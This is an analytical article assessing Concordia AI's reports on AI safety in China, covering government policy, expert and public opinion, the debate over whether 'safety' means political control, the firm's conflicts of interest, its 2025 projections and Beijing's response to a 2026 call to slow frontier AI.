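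Other Chinese developers also took steps on safety in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Z.AI had released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, and that Moonshot AI had curbed cyber offence in Kimi. In May 2026, results from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which also covers Western developers, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

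### Expert opinion

In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI described a small but influential group of Chinese experts who took extreme risks seriously. Some attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading Chinese and Western scientists meet. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
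- helping people develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

The Chinese signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity.

Concordia AI also found that several experts had begun to write about the biological risks of AI since the 2023 edition. Others wanted companies to devote a minimum share of their staff or funding to safety, an idea that had been almost absent from Chinese debate. The investor Kai-Fu Lee and two other leading figures suggested between 10% and 20%. The technology company Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on its large models already dealt with ethics, but Concordia AI could not verify this.

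Experts were also warning officials. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote about the possible "extinction of humanity" in Communist Party newspapers. His articles are some evidence against the suspicion that Chinese scientists talk about safety mainly to reassure foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also finds that explanation unlikely, though it says some experts may speak up to be seen as far-sighted.

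It is harder to tell how widely Chinese experts share these views, because several prominent Chinese initiatives on AI safety involve the same few people. Andrew Yao helped convene the dialogues, Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the dialogues' statements, and all three later became leaders of CnAISDA. Xue also spoke at Concordia AI's forum at WAIC in July 2026, where the subjects included self-improving AI.

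### Public opinion

The evidence on public opinion is the weakest part of the series. In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI concluded that the public still seemed to expect more benefit than harm from AI. People also seemed to think that frontier AI could cause human extinction, but that the risks were controllable. It cautioned readers about both conclusions because no poll had a fully representative sample, and the polls on frontier risks were the least representative.

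It found only one relevant new poll between the first two editions. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, conducted it in March 2024, and 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of them were under 35. The Paper did not clearly define "loss of control" or ask people to weigh the dangers against the benefits.

In 2025 Tse concluded, again from limited surveys, that the public expected more good than harm from AI. The samples are too poor to show whether opinion changed between the editions. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that many people in China see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and Western. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. People who trust the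 state to do that could easily tell a pollster that AI might escape control and still feel little alarm.

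## Does the report show that China takes AI risk seriously?

Tse thinks the report does show this. In a Time op-ed in August 2025, a few weeks after the third edition came out, he argued that China was taking AI safety seriously and that the United States should too. He based his argument partly on the report, so the op-ed is a useful test of how much the findings can support.

### Tse's argument

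Tse was criticizing an argument he considered widespread in American policy and technology circles. According to this argument, China doesn't care about AI safety, so regulation would only make the US fall behind, and racing ahead is safer.

He answered that Ding Xuexiang had compared safety to a car's brakes, the Politburo had held its session on AI, and the national emergency plan now listed AI safety. He added that regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and research on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. The op-ed links to Concordia AI's own 2025 edition for two of these claims, those about political priority and the number of standards.

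Tse then discussed diplomacy. American and Chinese officials had last met to discuss AI risks in May 2024. In September 2024, both sides hinted at a second round, but it never took place under Biden, which Tse called a missed opportunity. According to a summary of the op-ed on the website AllMind, the shared dangers he had in mind included biological misuse and loss of control.

Tse's facts rebut the claim that China doesn't care, which is so sweeping that a few counterexamples defeat it. But a partner in a safety agreement has to give something up, and most of these facts show only that China is attending to the risks. The number of new standards doesn't show how many deal with severe risks. The assessments and removals do burden companies, but Concordia AI's review of 2024 described the tests for registration as covering content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

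Tse's conclusion about talks may hold even without his premise. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2026 that each government will make its most important decisions about AI at home and out of self-interest. It still favoured talks because they can make systems in both countries safer and show each side what precautions the other takes or neglects. Those benefits are a reason to talk even to a government whose commitment is weak.

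### Safety or political control?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in July 2025 that outsiders were mistaking political control for a shared concern about AI risk. His main example is a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

The pledge's Chinese name, 人工智能安全承诺, uses the single word 安全 where the English version has "safety and security". Concordia AI translated the title as "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". The Chinese word also covers the state's rules on content, which an English reader would not learn from either translation.

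Colville connected the pledge to the national standard for generative AI, which ten of the 17 companies had helped to write. The pledge mentions red-teaming, for which the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that the company must update at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the standard's list of risks. One set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

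He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen named some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives.

The chatbot answers show that political rules shape Chinese models, but not what the companies meant by the pledge. The pledge's text is the best evidence against Colville's view, because it has two features that censorship alone would not explain. One section covers frontier safety research, including work on agents and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). The commitments also closely mirror those that companies from several countries had made in Seoul, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest in AI Frontiers (October 2025).

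Chinese policy has also moved in this direction since Colville wrote. According to a September 2026 column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's 2026 edition found that the authorities' concern had shifted from the content AI systems can produce to the actions they can take.

His objection still weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. A promise in a speech to give attention to 安全 proves little by itself. A count of standards also proves little, because many of them may concern content. The objection applies most strongly to the binding duties, because the tests a company must pass to register a model are largely political. The binding rules that protect minors from AI companions have a different purpose, but they don't address frontier risks.

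Documents that name a specific danger, such as loss of control, still count as evidence despite the objection, as do technical papers on these dangers. But official interest in the dangers can fade. *Abandoned?* (2025), an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, tracks a safety benchmark from CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. The first version, in April 2024, tested whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT kept publishing quarterly results, but the later updates covered much less.

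### Commitment or talk?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest asked whether CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, reflected a serious national commitment or was "mostly talk". They found several obstacles to its influence: it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

CnAISDA was also mainly a platform for talking to foreigners, a narrower purpose than many observers had expected. When the Third Plenum called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, they thought China might create an institute to test frontier models at home. Talking to foreigners became harder in March 2025, when the US put one of CnAISDA's founding members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and his co-authors expected it to discourage exchanges.

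The Carnegie Endowment study on which they based the article had proposed WAIC in July 2025 as an early test, to be judged by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed, since the premier opened the conference but the company commitments that followed were voluntary.

The best reply is that CnAISDA's members do the technical work themselves, so looking at CnAISDA alone misses it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both test models, which Elmgren, Singer and Guest called a promising sign. CnAISDA's structure as a network isn't evidence of insincerity either, since they noted that Canada and France had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

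The skeptics' doubts are strongest on company conduct. They proposed to judge Chinese developers by whether they kept their commitments, but few developers publish enough for anyone to check. Some may do more in private. Lee's September 2026 essay comparing the Chinese and American debates cited a press report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. That report is more plausible because DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment in 2026.

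Poor disclosure is also a problem outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. A year earlier, the institute had cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the government already regulates them. The failing grades are therefore good evidence that these companies' publicly disclosed safety practices are weak, but they don't reliably show that Chinese companies care less about safety than others do.

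### Concordia AI's interests

Concordia AI wants China and other countries to cooperate on AI safety, which gives it a reason to find that cooperation is possible. It also depends on access to Chinese officials, researchers and companies, and harsh criticism could put that access at risk.

The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, has a page on conflicts of interest, where Concordia AI stated that it was independent and took no money from any government or political group. It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said the work was unrelated to the report. It did not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any of them appear in the chapter on company practices.

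Concordia AI may also have conflicts of interest that don't involve fees. By May 2024 it had a senior advisory role on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, the body that announced the company pledge seven months later. In 2025 it also published its risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose research it counts. The 2024 statement could not cover these later events. It is worth checking whether the 2025 edition has its own disclosure, especially about the laboratory and the alliance.

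Outsiders can check much of the report themselves. Laws, standards and official speeches are public, and Concordia AI publishes a database of governance documents. Other researchers could also count the safety papers again using Concordia AI's published rules or different ones.

Selection matters more in the findings on expert opinion. In its review of 2024, which is separate from the report but covers the same five subjects, Concordia AI said it had focused on experts who were worried about frontier risks and acknowledged that others disagreed. A survey of these experts' views can show what they fear and whether officials listen to them, but not how common their worries are.

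The same review contains a better measure, because it also counts events that did not cover safety. At WAIC, 15 of 107 forums dealt with safety or governance in 2024, up from 10 of 133 in 2023. At the Zhongguancun Forum, another big technology conference, none of the AI forums did in either year.

The report is also more credible because it stresses how little developers published and how unevenly regulators enforced the rules. An organisation that wanted only to make China look good would probably not have stressed these findings.

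### The projections for 2025

Concordia AI's review of 2024 ended each of its five chapters with a look ahead. The table compares these projections with what happened.

| Projection for 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The government would carry out the Third Plenum's provision on AI safety oversight | AI safety entered the emergency plan and AI oversight entered the Cybersecurity Law, without new duties for developers | Too vague to judge |
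| The Paris summit offered China "substantial potential for engagement" | China sent a vice premier, and CnAISDA was launched there | Borne out |
| China could contribute to UN work on AI for developing countries | More than 70 countries and organisations attended a meeting of its UN group in May | Borne out |
| The G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, might become more prominent in China's AI diplomacy | The review set no measure of prominence | Too vague to judge |
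| China could be open to an AI dialogue with the Trump administration | The dialogue began only in May 2026 | Not borne out in 2025 |
| Safety research would keep its momentum and might accelerate | Output rose from 18 papers a month in 2024 to about 36 in June 2025 | Borne out |
| Many papers would still deal with alignment and robustness, and more forward-looking work could increase | The review did not define "large number" or "forward looking" | Too vague to judge |
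| Research on the safety of agents would increase | In 2024, 17 papers had "agent" in the title | Open until someone repeats the count |
| Major technology conferences would discuss safety more | WAIC held its first plenary session on AI safety | Borne out at WAIC |
| Unofficial dialogues might struggle to produce concrete cooperation | The review did not say what would count as concrete | Too vague to judge |
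| Chinese debate would centre on balancing development and safety | Almost any outcome would fit | Too vague to judge |
| Chinese companies might receive independent safety ratings | The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in July | Borne out |

This record is respectable but shows little foresight, because most of the projections were hard to get wrong. Concordia AI hedged them with "may", "could" or "potential" and gave no probabilities. On the hardest questions, such as whether a national AI law would advance and how companies would carry out their pledges, it described the uncertainty but made no forecast.

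Concordia AI's interpretation of the research data was bolder and less accurate. Because research output had been steady throughout 2024, Concordia AI suggested that interest in frontier safety might have levelled off. Output had risen by June 2025, which suggests that it had underestimated Chinese interest in safety.

### Concern without slowing down

A dispute in September 2026 showed that a government can worry about AI and still refuse to slow it down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

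The proposal came from the heads of American companies, not their government. Trump played down the calls to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Lee wrote that Trump later called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

In his essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked the US to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The News International quoted his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". China would have helped preserve its own disadvantage by joining the slowdown.

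Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The word "fearmongering" suggests that the ministry considered the warnings exaggerated. But in the same month China issued version 3.0 of its governance framework, which covers risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and AI that improves itself. Wagner, a co-author of Concordia AI's 2025 edition, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government "than people might assume". He has an interest in finding it, but Amodei and the framework do list some of the same risks.

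Lee argues that the main Chinese debate over how to respond to those risks is between control and speed, while Americans debate safety against speed. She points to a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who named six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

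China's economic plans also favour speed. The government's "AI+" initiative sets targets for the use of AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Slower development of frontier models would not necessarily prevent this, since companies could deploy existing models more widely. But officials who must meet these targets have little reason to welcome a slowdown.

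Beijing's refusal is still an imperfect test of its willingness to slow down. The proposal came with chip controls, so the refusal doesn't show how China would respond to limits that applied equally to both countries. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the firm Trivium China, also described a "willingness to slow model releases" in China as part of a long-term strategy for competing in AI. But slowing a release is a smaller step than slowing development, since a company can hold one model back while it trains a stronger one.

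Individual researchers can feel the same conflict. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expected AI to match or surpass him at his job within a year. He wrote that other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also feared that a few companies would control the best AI, and he particularly didn't want Anthropic to be one of them.

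Some Chinese experts see room for cooperation that doesn't require a slowdown. When the new dialogue with the US began in May 2026, Concordia AI summarised the views of one expert, who thought a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She recommended narrower projects, such as exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments agreed on an incident channel that September, which doesn't require either of them to delay a model.
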